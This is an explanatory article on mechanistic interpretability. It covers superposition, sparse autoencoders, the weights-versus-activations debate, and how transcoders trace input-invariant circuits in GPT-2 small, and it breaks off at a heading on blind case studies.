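# Finding circuits before features in neural networks with transcoders and weight decomposition

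## What are features and circuits, and what does a weight matrix read and write?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how the arithmetic inside a trained neural network turns an input into an output. Developers choose an architecture and a training procedure, and the procedure adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the outputs are good. The resulting program works, but its developers can't understand it by reading those numbers. To explain it, researchers have to break it into parts small enough to study separately, and they disagree about what the parts are. Two families of methods, transcoders and parameter decomposition, look for the parts in the network's computations rather than in the intermediate values that pass between them.

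### Weights, activations and the layers of a transformer

A network's weights, or parameters, are numbers that stay fixed after training and are stored in rectangular tables called weight matrices. Its activations are the numbers it computes for a particular input. A typical layer multiplies a list of activations (a vector) by a weight matrix, then applies a nonlinearity, a simple function that acts on each number separately. The examples below use ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Without nonlinearities, a stack of matrices would be equivalent to a single matrix, so adding layers would not let the network compute anything new. Nonlinearities are also the main reason networks are hard to break into parts.

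The language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are transformers. A transformer cuts its text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector for each one. From then on every token position carries one vector, and each layer adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel, since it does no processing of its own. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write layer $\ell$ as two additions, one for attention and one for a multi-layer perceptron (MLP):

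$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

So the stream at any depth equals the original token vector plus everything that the layers so far have added. (Both works leave out a normalisation step before each layer. For a fixed input it amounts to little more than a rescaling.)

A layer reads from the residual stream by multiplying it by one matrix, and writes its result back by multiplying by another. Because both operations are linear, multiplying an early layer's output matrix by a much later layer's input matrix gives a direct connection between the two, which Elhage and colleagues call virtual weights. Many neurons have to share the stream, though. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the stream's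 dimensions by about 100 to one.

The MLP treats each token position separately. It consists of two matrices with a nonlinearity $\sigma$ between them:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$$

Each entry of the long middle vector is a neuron. Row $i$ of $W_1$ determines what neuron $i$ reads from the stream, and column $i$ of $W_2$ determines what it adds when it is active. An MLP layer is therefore a sum of neurons, each with one input direction, one output direction and a threshold between them.

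Attention moves information between positions through several heads in parallel, each of which performs two computations. The query and key matrices (the QK circuit) produce a score for every pair of positions, and these scores determine how much each earlier token contributes to the current one. The value and output matrices (the OV circuit) determine what gets copied from a token once the head attends to it. Elhage and colleagues point out that, because the two computations are separate, a head in a one-layer model that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The QK circuit links "in" and "at" back to "keep", but the OV circuit's effect depends only on "keep", so the head raises both "mind" and "bay" after either word.

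Many later methods rely on the same division. A researcher runs the model once, records the attention patterns, and holds them fixed while studying the rest of the computation. With the patterns fixed, attention becomes a linear operation that is easy to trace, but the trace no longer explains why a head attended where it did.

### Features, circuits and superposition

A direction in a layer is a weighted combination of its activations and can be pictured as an arrow in the space of all possible activation vectors. The dot product of the activation vector with the arrow, computed by multiplying matching entries and adding the results, measures how strongly an input points along that direction. A neuron is the special case in which the arrow lies along a single axis. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) use "neuron" only where something in the architecture,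 such as a nonlinearity, makes the axes special. The residual stream has no such axes, because rotating it and every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match would leave the model's behaviour unchanged.

A feature is a property of the input that the network responds to, such as a mention of a particular famous person. Researchers have not agreed on a more exact definition. *Zoom In*, a 2020 essay on image-recognition networks, proposed that features are the fundamental units of a network, that they correspond to directions, and that weights connect them into circuits. A circuit, in the broad sense, is a set of connected parts, such as features, neurons or whole attention heads, that together carry out a computation. Researchers who start from activations identify a feature with a direction, while those who start from circuits identify it with whatever sets off a particular mechanism,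 meaning a part of the computation that only some inputs use.

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several things that seem unrelated, so a neuron often does not correspond to a single feature. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that attention heads are also polysemantic. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions.

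An example with three features in two dimensions shows how this can work. The features have directions $w_1 = (1, 0)$, $w_2 = (-0.5, 0.87)$ and $w_3 = (-0.5, -0.87)$, which point to the corners of an equilateral triangle. The dot product of any two of them is −0.5. If only feature 1 is present, the activation vector is $(1, 0)$, and reading along the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The two negative values are interference, the effect of one feature on the readings of the others, and a ReLU removes them. All three features can therefore share two dimensions without error if only one is present at a time. If features 1 and 2 occur together, the reading for each is 0.5 instead of 1, and if all three occur, their vectors cancel. When each feature appears independently on one token in a hundred, two or more occur together on only about three tokens in 10,000, so the loss is small. Neither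 axis represents a single feature. The first coordinate is 1 for feature 1 and −0.5 for each of the others, so a neuron on that axis would respond to all three.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues showed that training can produce such arrangements without anyone designing them. They trained small networks to compress a list of artificial features into fewer dimensions and then recover it, and they varied how often each feature was zero. Networks with no nonlinearity never kept more features than they had dimensions. Networks with a ReLU at the output did keep more when the features were usually zero, and the features' directions settled into regular shapes. Each feature took up half a dimension in an opposite pair, two thirds of a dimension in a triangle and two fifths in a pentagon.

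It is less certain whether large language models do the same. Barez and colleagues still call superposition a hypothesis for these models, and they cite work in which polysemantic neurons arose even though there were no more features than neurons. Superposition would also affect the weights. In the triangle, a unit that reads along $w_1$ has a connection of −0.5 to features 2 and 3, whether or not that connection is useful. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) treat such interference weights as a central obstacle to explaining a model's circuits in general rather than one example at a time.

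If features outnumber dimensions, older statistical methods such as principal component analysis fail because they cannot return more directions than there are dimensions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can. It is a small two-layer network that researchers train on activation vectors $h$ from one place in a model. Its encoder computes $z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{in}h + b_{in})$, a vector with many more entries than $h$, and each entry is called a latent. Its decoder reconstructs the activations as $W_{out}z$, so each latent contributes a fixed direction scaled by the latent's value. Training minimises the average of $\|h - W_{out}z\|^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises the sum of the latents' values, which pushes most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. Training uses this sum in place of L0, the number of latents active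 at once, because L0 has zero slope almost everywhere and so gradient descent cannot minimise it. Researchers usually fix the decoder directions at length one, since otherwise the SAE could reduce the penalty by shrinking every latent and lengthening every direction. The penalty still makes active latents smaller than they should be, so some newer versions drop it and keep only the $k$ largest latents. Each latent is a unit that the SAE has learned, and it may or may not match a feature that the model uses.

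Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a feature basis as SAEs, which makes plain neurons a stronger alternative to SAEs than their reputation suggests.

### Rank-one pieces of a weight matrix

Weights can be split up too. The simplest piece is a rank-one matrix, the outer product $uv^\top$ of two vectors, whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is $u_i v_j$. Take $u = (3, 1)$ and $v = (1, 2)$:

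$$uv^\top = \begin{bmatrix}3\\1\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}1&2\end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix}3&6\\1&2\end{bmatrix}$$

To apply this matrix to an input $x$, one can take the dot product $v \cdot x$, which is a single number, and multiply $u$ by it. For $x = (2, 1)$, the dot product is 4 and the output is $(12, 4)$. The input $x = (-2, 1)$ is orthogonal to $v$, so the dot product and the output are both zero. The piece is unused on that input, and deleting it would change nothing there. Adding any multiple of $(-2, 1)$ to another input also leaves the output unchanged. The output always lies along $u$, and the input affects only its size and sign. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) therefore describes $v$ as what such a piece reads and $u$ as what it writes.

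Any matrix is a sum of pieces like this. One recipe is to take each column as a write direction and pair it with a read direction that picks out the matching input coordinate. Another goes row by row, and there are endless others. Here is one small matrix in three versions:

$$\begin{bmatrix}3&1\\1&3\end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix}1\\0\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}3&1\end{bmatrix} + \begin{bmatrix}0\\1\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}1&3\end{bmatrix}$$

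$$= 2\begin{bmatrix}1\\1\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}1&1\end{bmatrix} + \begin{bmatrix}1\\-1\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}1&-1\end{bmatrix}$$

$$= \begin{bmatrix}2\\0\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}1&0\end{bmatrix} + \begin{bmatrix}0\\2\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}0&1\end{bmatrix} + \begin{bmatrix}1\\1\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}1&1\end{bmatrix}$$

All three give the same output for every input, so nothing in the matrix itself says which one describes the network's working parts.

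Singular value decomposition (SVD) is the standard way to choose. It requires the read directions to be at right angles to one another, and likewise the write directions, and it ranks the pieces by how much they stretch their input. In the example it selects the second version, with stretches of 4 and 2. The SVD depends only on the matrix, so it returns the same pieces whatever the next step is, and this is a problem when a nonlinearity follows. If the input is $(2, -1)$, the matrix gives $(5, -1)$, and passing the two outputs through ReLUs gives $(5, 0)$. In the row-by-row version, the first piece supplies the 5 and the second supplies only the −1 that the ReLU discards, so the first piece is enough to explain the result. The SVD pieces supply $(2, 2)$ and $(3, -3)$, and removing either one changes the result. The SVD is the better account if the next step instead adds the two outputs, because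 its second piece always writes equal and opposite amounts, which sum to zero and so have no effect on any input's result.

Superposition causes a further problem for SVD. Suppose a matrix is the sum of three pieces, each of which reads and writes one of the triangle's three feature directions. The sum $w_1w_1^\top + w_2w_2^\top + w_3w_3^\top$ equals 1.5 times the identity matrix, which makes every vector 1.5 times as long, so the three directions can't be recovered from the matrix alone. SVD can return only two pieces for a matrix of this size, and here any two perpendicular directions would be equally valid. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) objects more generally that SVD cannot identify mechanisms in superposition, and that it handles one layer at a time while a mechanism may run through several. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*,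 therefore allow more rank-one pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, and choose among the possible splits by their effects on the rest of the network.

SVD still has defenders. It needs no training and works on the model's own weights, and *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* reports interpretable rank-one pieces in MLP matrices. But the ranking by stretch may be unreliable, because *Small Singular Values Matter* found signs of learned structure among the smallest stretches as well as the largest.

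### Two orders of work

Researchers have mostly found features in the activations first, usually with an SAE or a related tool, and then traced how those features affect one another and the output. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe their team's approach this way in *Circuit Tracing*.

Researchers can also work in the reverse order, first splitting the weights, or the mapping from a layer's input to its output, into simple circuits, and then inferring the features from what those circuits read and write. *Attribution based parameter decomposition*, a post by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, gives the example of a part that stores the fact that the sky is blue, whose weights could be spread over many neurons in several layers.

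## Why look for circuits before features?

The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) agrees with *Zoom In* that features are the fundamental units. On that view it makes sense to find the features first, but the usual tool for finding them, the SAE, does not use the weights that connect them, because its training loss depends only on activations from one place in the network. If two networks produced the same activations there but used them differently, the same training run would give both the same SAE. Barez and colleagues similarly write that feature analysis describes activation vectors in isolation. A latent may show that a prompt contains a Polish surname, but it does not show how the network recognised the name or what it did next.

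### Why the link between two latents depends on the input

Training one SAE on an MLP's input and another on its output, then measuring how strongly each earlier latent drives each later one, does not produce general rules. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) explain why in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*. Suppose an experiment on one prompt shows that a latent for Polish surnames helps to activate a later latent. The experiment cannot rule out that English surnames also activate the later latent, or that on some other prompts the Polish-surname latent is active and the later one is not. Dunefsky and colleagues want input-invariant descriptions, which hold for the model as a whole and not just for one prompt.

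The difficulty shows up in the standard measure of a link, input-times-gradient. It multiplies the earlier latent's value $z$ by the slope of the later latent $z'$ with respect to it, and the chain rule splits that slope at the MLP's output $y$:

$$z\,\frac{\partial z'}{\partial z} = z\left(\frac{\partial z'}{\partial y}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial z}\right)$$

The value $z$ naturally varies from prompt to prompt. The trouble is that $\partial y/\partial z$ varies as well. For an MLP with ReLU neurons, and while the later latent is active, the whole expression equals

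$$z\; e^\top W_2\, D(h)\, W_1\, d$$

where $d$ is the direction that the earlier latent adds to the MLP's input $h$, and $e$ is the direction that the later latent reads from the MLP's output. $D(h)$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every neuron that is active on this input and a 0 for every other neuron. Everything except $z$ and $D(h)$ is fixed. In a purely linear layer $D(h)$ would disappear, and one product of fixed matrices would describe the link on every input.

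An MLP with a single neuron can show the effect. Suppose the neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(p + q + t - 1)$, where $p$ is a latent for Polish surnames, $q$ one for English surnames and $t$ one for a title such as "Professor", and the later latent equals the neuron's output. For "Professor Kowalski", with $p = 0.8$ and $t = 1$, the slope is 1 and the Polish-surname latent gets a score of 0.8. For "Kowalski" alone, $p$ is still 0.8, but the neuron is off, so the slope and the score are both zero. "Professor Smith" would also switch the neuron on. The true rule is "a surname after a title", but a researcher who tested only the first prompt could easily conclude that it was "a Polish surname". Averaging doesn't solve this. If one Polish surname in ten follows a title, the average score is 0.08, which is wrong for every prompt. A real MLP has thousands of neurons, and a typical SAE latent is a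 mixture of very many of them.

Dunefsky and colleagues instead propose the transcoder, which separates each link into a part that varies with the input and a part that is fixed. Splitting the weights does not automatically remove the dependence on the input. Bushnaq and colleagues, who split weight matrices into pieces, also use gradients to trace connections between the pieces, and they acknowledge that the resulting numbers depend on the prompt.

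### Other problems with sparse autoencoders

Sharkey's June 2025 essay *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* lists "anomalies" that SAE research has not resolved. The first is the lack of a satisfactory definition of a feature, which Sharkey suspects is behind many of the others. Some definitions are stricter. For example, *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* defines a feature as a direction in activation space with a specific function in the model. But checking whether a direction has a function requires looking at the model's computation.

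The features an SAE finds also depend on its size. A small SAE misses some features, and a larger one tends to break a general latent into several narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting. An extremely large SAE could memorise the data by giving each training example its own latent. In feature absorption, a narrow latent takes over some of a general latent's cases. For example, a latent for words beginning with S might stay off for "snake" because a separate snake latent already covers the initial letter. Splitting and absorption both make the latents sparser, so training favours them whether or not the network works that way. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) concludes that SAE features are not a unique decomposition of the activations and therefore leave the network's mechanisms underdetermined.

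An SAE returns a list of separate latents, which doesn't explain why their directions are arranged as they are. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post written at Apollo Research, gives an example from GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. SAEs trained on its first activations find latents for a token's position in the text. Those activations lie along a curve, and each latent covers a short stretch of it. The SAE doesn't show that the latents form a curve, or whether later layers divide it at the same points. Representations spread over several layers or attention heads are also a problem, since an SAE is normally applied to one place at a time. Sharkey notes that it isn't clear what it means for such a feature to be present. Researchers have proposed partial solutions for layers and for heads, but in Sharkey's view these don't fit together.

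The Apollo Research post attributes these difficulties to a mismatch between features of the activations, which describe the statistics of one layer, and features of the model, which the model uses in its computations. Suppose a network is given blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and its later layers use colour and shape separately, so that it uses two features for each object. An SAE can achieve greater sparsity by giving each of the four kinds of object its own latent, so that only one is active at a time. These latents would be easy to interpret, but the network doesn't compute with them. Both descriptions fit the same activations, so choosing between them requires examining the weights that act on those activations.

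In a second example, ten ReLU neurons together approximate $x^2$. The output uses only one direction in the neurons' ten-dimensional space, and the other nine dimensions are by-products of the approximation. There is no reason to expect an SAE trained on the ten activations to return that direction, although it is obvious from the output weights. In a large layer that runs thousands of such computations through overlapping sets of neurons, it wouldn't be obvious from the weights either, and finding it would take a systematic method.

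A reply defending *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* in the post's comments concedes that the argument is not conclusive. The examples show that sparsity and good reconstruction are weak evidence that an SAE has found the network's own features, but not that it never does. Another commenter defends studying activations, arguing that someone who knows all the weights of a classifier that separates A from B still can't say whether it is safe without knowing what A and B are. Work that starts from circuits also has to address this, and in practice it does so by running the network on real text and looking at what activates each circuit.

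Interpretable latents are also weaker evidence than they appear. To score an SAE, researchers often have a language model describe what activates each latent, then test whether the description predicts the latent's activity on new text. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that these scores are about the same for trained networks and networks with random weights. A good score can therefore reflect patterns in the text rather than anything the network has learned. Goodfire, a company that works on weight decomposition, quotes one of its researchers as saying that SAEs reveal a lot about the dataset and not so much about the computations.

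### Sharkey's redefinition and Shai's objection

Sharkey proposes defining features as "properties of the input that activate particular mechanisms". This requires a definition of a mechanism, which parameter decomposition has to supply. In parameter decomposition, mechanisms are parts that add up to the network's original weights, chosen so that any one input needs as few of them as possible and each is as simple as possible. Sharkey infers that computations are more fundamental than representations, which reverses the usual view that features are the basic units.

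If this is right, it would explain several anomalies. Directions would be arranged as they are because particular mechanisms have to act on their region of the space. A representation that seems to be spread over three layers would be the effect of one mechanism with weights in all three. Feature splitting should stop, because the parts of a weight decomposition have to add up to a fixed set of weights, while an SAE can keep adding latents. Sharkey cautions that all this holds "in theory", and that in June 2025 the methods were not yet scalable or robust enough to test it.

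The argument about splitting looks incomplete, since anyone can cut a part into smaller parts with the same sum. Bushnaq and colleagues, including Sharkey, later also required the output to stay about the same when any combination of the parts that an input doesn't need is removed. Needlessly narrow parts fail that test. They also say they aren't confident that they chose the best measure of simplicity, and a different measure could lead to different mechanisms and so different features.

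Adam Shai, replying to the essay, doubted that it gave any reason to prefer weights to activations. Shai took Sharkey's central passage, replaced "Parameter Decomposition" with "Activation Decomposition", and described mechanisms as circuits of linearly decomposed activations. With those changes, the passage still made a coherent argument. Shai added that people who call features fundamental usually assume that a representation counts only if the network uses it, which is why they test features by intervening on them.

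Sharkey replied that parameter decomposition should resemble SAE research because it keeps most of its ideas, and that the essay had not called it a new paradigm. Sharkey still thought it different in important ways, and likely to make ideas such as "feature" and "circuit" less confusing. Sharkey did not identify a step that fails in Shai's version, but there is one. The weights are fixed, so we can check whether a proposed set of parts adds up to them, while a dictionary of activations has no comparable total to match. Shai still seems right that the redefinition alone favours neither side, and the case for weights depends on whether the extra constraints lead to better parts in practice.

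### How far work on activations has got

Researchers who start from activations have also looked for circuits. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of every layer of Pythia-70M, a small open language model. They then gave the model pairs of prompts such as "The teacher" and "The teachers" and measured its preference between "is" and "are". They defined a latent's importance as the change in that preference when they replaced the latent's value with its value on the other prompt. Running this test for every latent would take too long, so they estimated the effects from gradients at ten points between the two values. They estimated the importance of connections between latents in the same way, averaged the estimates over many examples, and kept the latents and connections that exceeded a threshold.

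Marks and colleagues tested a circuit by setting everything outside it to its average value. Fewer than 100 nodes preserved most of the model's performance on subject–verb agreement, while preserving half took around 1,500 neurons. This comparison somewhat overstates the SAEs' advantage, because some of the nodes are error terms, each holding everything that an SAE failed to reconstruct at one place. Performance fell severely without the error terms in the residual stream. Marks and colleagues also use "neuron" for any single coordinate, including those with no nonlinearity before them, so the result is weaker evidence about true MLP neurons.

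The circuits were still informative. One circuit, for sentences like "The athlete that the managers like", had 86 nodes. Some of its latents detect whether the subject is singular or plural, and others carry that information past the end of the relative clause, but the circuit accounted for only 21% of the model's performance. In a more practical test, Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses on data where gender predicted the profession perfectly. On balanced data, it got the profession right 61.9% of the time, and its answers matched gender 87.4% of the time. After a person removed the latents that seemed irrelevant to the task, accuracy rose to 88.5% and the match with gender fell to 54.0%. This is good evidence that the latents affect behaviour in roughly the way their labels suggest. But the connections are averages over chosen examples, so they lack the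 input-invariance that Dunefsky and colleagues ask for.

Jacobian SAEs go further towards the computation. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, train two SAEs together, one on an MLP's input $x$ and one on its output $y$, and penalise the connections between their latents $s_x$ and $s_y$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{MSE}(x,\hat{x}) + \mathrm{MSE}(y,\hat{y}) + \frac{\lambda}{k^2}\sum_{i,j}\left|J_{ij}\right|, \qquad J_{ij} = \frac{\partial s_{y,i}}{\partial s_{x,j}}$$

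The first two terms measure how well the SAEs reconstruct the activations. The third adds up the sizes of the entries in the Jacobian, the table of slopes from input latents to output latents. Penalising this sum favours latents for which each output depends on only a few inputs. Farnik and colleagues compare this to the difference between a computer function with five arguments and one with 32,000. The full table is far too large to compute, but each SAE keeps only its $k = 32$ largest latents for each token, so at most 1,024 slopes matter. Training a pair of SAEs this way on Pythia-70M took 72 minutes, compared with 33 for one ordinary SAE.

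On Pythia models with up to 410 million parameters, the method greatly reduced the number of large slopes. Reconstruction was only slightly worse, and interpretability scores were similar. The slopes were smaller overall in trained networks than in networks with random weights, and the penalty had a larger effect in the trained networks. Interpretability scores don't show this contrast, so the sparse connections probably reflect something the network has learned.

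Farnik and colleagues also tested whether the slopes stay accurate for larger changes. They lowered an input latent by 1, where a typical value was 2.5, and in 97.7% of pairs the slope predicted the change in the output latent almost exactly. But they changed one latent at a time and kept the rest of the input fixed, so the slope could still be different on another prompt. The method also handles only one MLP layer at a time. It still addresses much of the criticism of ordinary SAEs, because it chooses features partly by what the next computation does with them.

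### Where transcoders belong

A transcoder is a wide MLP with few active latents, trained to predict the original MLP's output from its input. An ordinary SAE only reconstructs the activations it receives, so a transcoder is closer to a model of the computation. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* lists transcoders among the methods that use the network's structure, but says the basic versions probably can't handle all of its examples.

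Bushnaq and colleagues classify transcoders as activation-based, because training fits simple functions to the activations at different layers. A transcoder has a different functional form from the network, with its own latents in place of the original neurons, so it is hard to connect its explanation to the network's weights. As a result, they say, someone who wants to change a behaviour by editing weights doesn't know which ones to edit, and it is hard to predict whether the explanation will hold on other kinds of text.

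Both descriptions are accurate, but they rely on different properties. Each transcoder latent has a read direction and a write direction, so it is a small circuit, and its feature is whatever activates it. In that respect, transcoders fit the circuits-first order. But training compares only the transcoder's outputs with the MLP's. If two MLPs computed the same outputs on the training text in different ways, the same transcoder would match both equally well, while a decomposition of their weights would have to distinguish them.

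## How does a transcoder show what an MLP layer computes?

Researchers had discussed training a sparse model to predict an MLP's output before 2024, but Dunefsky and colleagues turned the idea into a method for tracing circuits. They trained one transcoder for each of the 12 MLP layers of GPT-2 small. A transcoder takes the MLP's own input $x$ at one token position, computes a long vector of latents $z$, and uses them to predict the MLP's output:

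$$z(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \mathrm{TC}(x) = W_{dec}\,z(x) + b_{dec}$$

Training adjusts the two matrices and the two bias vectors to minimise the average of

$$\|\mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x)\|^2 + \lambda\,\|z(x)\|_1$$

A transcoder has the same architecture and sparsity penalty as an SAE and differs only in its training target. Training therefore needs two activation vectors for every token, the MLP's input and its output. In 2024, Dunefsky and colleagues could find no other drawback that SAEs did not share.

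Transcoders are much wider than the layers they imitate. Each MLP in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons. *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2025) trains transcoders for this model with 24,576 latents and 37.7 million weights, about eight times as many weights as the MLP has. The sparsity penalty compensates for the width by leaving only a few latents active on a given token, so a reader has to consider only those few.

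A transcoder never fits its MLP perfectly. When Dunefsky and colleagues replaced all 12 MLPs with transcoders at once, the model's next-token loss rose from 3.59 to 4.23, roughly the difference between choosing among 36 equally likely tokens and choosing among 69. The first and last layers had the worst fits, and leaving those two MLPs in place lowered the loss to 4.06.

The design is still in use. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses one transcoder per layer because cross-layer transcoders, whose latents can write to several layers, take more compute to train and run. But cross-layer transcoders are generally sparser for the same accuracy.

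### Each latent is a small circuit

Writing the transcoder out one latent at a time makes its parts visible:

$$\mathrm{TC}(x) = b_{dec} + \sum_i \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i \cdot x + b_i)\; d_i$$

Here $e_i$ is row $i$ of $W_{enc}$ and $d_i$ is column $i$ of $W_{dec}$. Latent $i$ takes the dot product of the input with its read direction $e_i$ and, if the result exceeds a threshold set by $b_i$, adds a multiple of its write direction $d_i$ to the output. While active, it acts as the rank-one matrix $d_i e_i^\top$ plus a constant. An MLP neuron has the same form, so a latent could relearn one of the network's own neurons, and *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that many do.

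The one-neuron MLP from the previous section computed $\mathrm{ReLU}(p + q + t - 1)$ from latents for Polish surnames, English surnames and titles, and the link from $p$ switched off when there was no title. Suppose a transcoder learns a latent whose input is $p + q + t$, with a threshold of 1. The surname contributes 0.8 to this input in both "Professor Kowalski" and "Kowalski". The title raises the total to 1.8, which activates the latent, but without it the total is only 0.8 and the latent stays off. The weights into and out of the latent are the same for every prompt, so we can read the rule "a surname after a title" from three weights and a threshold. The variation between prompts appears only in whether the latent is active.

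This example is easy because it has one neuron. A real layer has thousands, and a transcoder replaces their thresholds with a few, provided its predictions are accurate.

### Attribution between two latents

Consider a latent in a later layer, with read direction $e'$. If a transcoder stands in for one earlier MLP, that MLP adds $\sum_i z_i(x)\,d_i$ plus a constant to the residual stream. Its share of the later latent's reading is the dot product with $e'$:

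$$e' \cdot \sum_i z_i(x)\,d_i = \sum_i z_i(x)\,(d_i \cdot e')$$

So the attribution from earlier latent $i$ to the later latent is

$$a_i(x) = z_i(x)\;(d_i \cdot e')$$

This is still input-times-gradient, the measure that caused trouble for SAEs, but the gradient is now $d_i \cdot e'$, which depends only on weights. Only the activation $z_i(x)$ depends on the text.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the later latent responds to surnames, with $e' = (1, 1, 0)$ and a threshold of 0.5. Three earlier latents write to the stream at the same token. "Pulaski" is both a Polish surname and the name of several American towns, so it activates the place-name latent as well.

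| Earlier latent | Write direction $d_i$ | $d_i \cdot e'$ | Activation, "Kowalski" | Attribution, "Kowalski" | Activation, "Pulaski" | Attribution, "Pulaski" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish surname | (2, 0, 1) | 2 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| English surname | (0, 1.5, 1) | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Place name | (−1, 0, 2) | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The attributions add up to 1.6 for "Kowalski" and 1.0 for "Pulaski". Subtracting the threshold gives the later latent an activation of 1.1 on the first and 0.5 on the second. Every activation differs between the two words, but the third column is the same for any text. It also shows that a place name would have counted against the surname, which neither attribution column shows for "Kowalski".

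The separation is less clean in a real transformer because the normalisation before each layer depends on the input. Dunefsky and colleagues treat its scale as a constant on each input, so all the dot products for a given later latent change by the same factor and keep their order. The formula also covers only the direct path between two latents. The earlier latent may also affect the later one through latents in the layers between them, and tracing those effects requires longer paths.

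A large dot product also gives only the effect that the earlier latent would have if it were active, and some latents are rarely active on the texts that matter. Some large values are probably interference. Dunefsky and colleagues tested how well the dot products predict average attributions on real text, using two later latents. For a latent in layer 5, six of the ten earlier latents with the largest dot products were also in the top ten by average attribution. For a latent in layer 8, only three were. Among the top 50, the overlap was 44% for the layer 5 latent and 14% for the layer 8 latent. Overlap by chance would be well under 1%, so the weights are informative, but a ranked list of dot products is not a reliable list of the causes at work in ordinary text.

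### Paths through attention, and the search for a subgraph

An explanation that involves earlier words has to pass through attention. When a head at position $t$ attends to position $s$ with weight $A_{ts}$, it adds $A_{ts}W_{OV}$ times the stream at $s$ to the stream at $t$, where $W_{OV}$ is the product of the head's output and value matrices. Substituting the earlier latent's contribution gives

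$$a_i = z_i(x_s)\; A_{ts}\; \left(e'^{\top} W_{OV}\, d_i\right)$$

The last factor is again fixed. If it is 1.5, and an earlier latent with an activation of 0.8 receives half of the head's attention, the attribution is $0.8 \times 0.5 \times 1.5 = 0.6$. On a text where the attention weight is 0.1, the attribution falls to 0.12. The vector $W_{OV}^\top e'$ acts as a read direction at the earlier position, so the trace can continue from there as before. Dunefsky and colleagues take the attention weights as given.

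The search for a circuit on one prompt starts from a latent of interest. It computes that latent's attributions from every earlier latent, at every position, both directly and through attention heads, and keeps the $k$ largest. It then repeats the calculation for each latent it kept, using that latent's read direction as the new starting point. This produces up to $k^2$ longer paths, and the search again keeps the best $k$. It continues until the paths reach the desired length.

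The fixed factors multiply along a path of active latents. In the "Kowalski" example, suppose an even earlier latent has an activation of 0.5 and a dot product of 1.2 with the Polish-surname latent's read direction. The path through both contributes $0.5 \times 1.2 \times 2 = 1.2$ of the 1.6 that reaches the later latent. The method then merges the paths into a graph, in which a latent's score is the sum over all the paths that contain it. Extra nodes account for bias terms, the transcoders' errors and paths that the search dropped.

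With SAEs, the same search would stop at the first MLP it reached. An SAE latent on the MLP's output has a write direction but no matching read direction on the input side of the nonlinearity, so the search could not continue through the MLP. But the search is greedy and can discard a weak early step that would have led to an important one. When Dunefsky and colleagues studied a latent that responds mostly to the word "caught", they found that the search missed part of the model's computation.

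### Reading a latent from the weights

De-embedding computes the fixed factor for each token in the model's vocabulary. It takes the dot product of the latent's read direction with the token's embedding, instead of with an earlier latent's write direction. This ranks the tokens by how strongly they would activate the latent, without running the model.

For one latent in the first transcoder of GPT-2 small, the top of the list consists of pieces of surnames such as "kowski", "owicz" and "chenko". Dunefsky and colleagues call it a Polish-surname latent, although "chenko" is a typical ending of Ukrainian names. Another latent in the same layer has "Burnett", "Hawkins" and "Robertson" near the top of its list.

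De-embedding works best in the first layer, where the token's own vector still makes up much of the stream. Deeper latents depend more on what other layers have written, so Dunefsky and colleagues interpreted them in two steps. For a latent in layer 6, they computed its dot products with the write directions of all the first-layer latents, and the Polish-surname and English-surname latents stood out. They concluded that the layer 6 latent detects surnames in general. On one input, however, three other first-layer latents contributed most, which again shows that what would activate a latent can differ from what usually does.

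The inference here goes from circuits to features. The usual method is instead to collect the texts that activate a latent and look for a pattern. Dunefsky and colleagues also did this for 30 latents in layer 8 and found a pattern in 29. Five of these respond to a single token, four to different forms of one verb, and the other 20 to something more complex. But a person who sees the texts first may find a pattern too easily, so the researchers also designed a harder test.

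### The blind case studies

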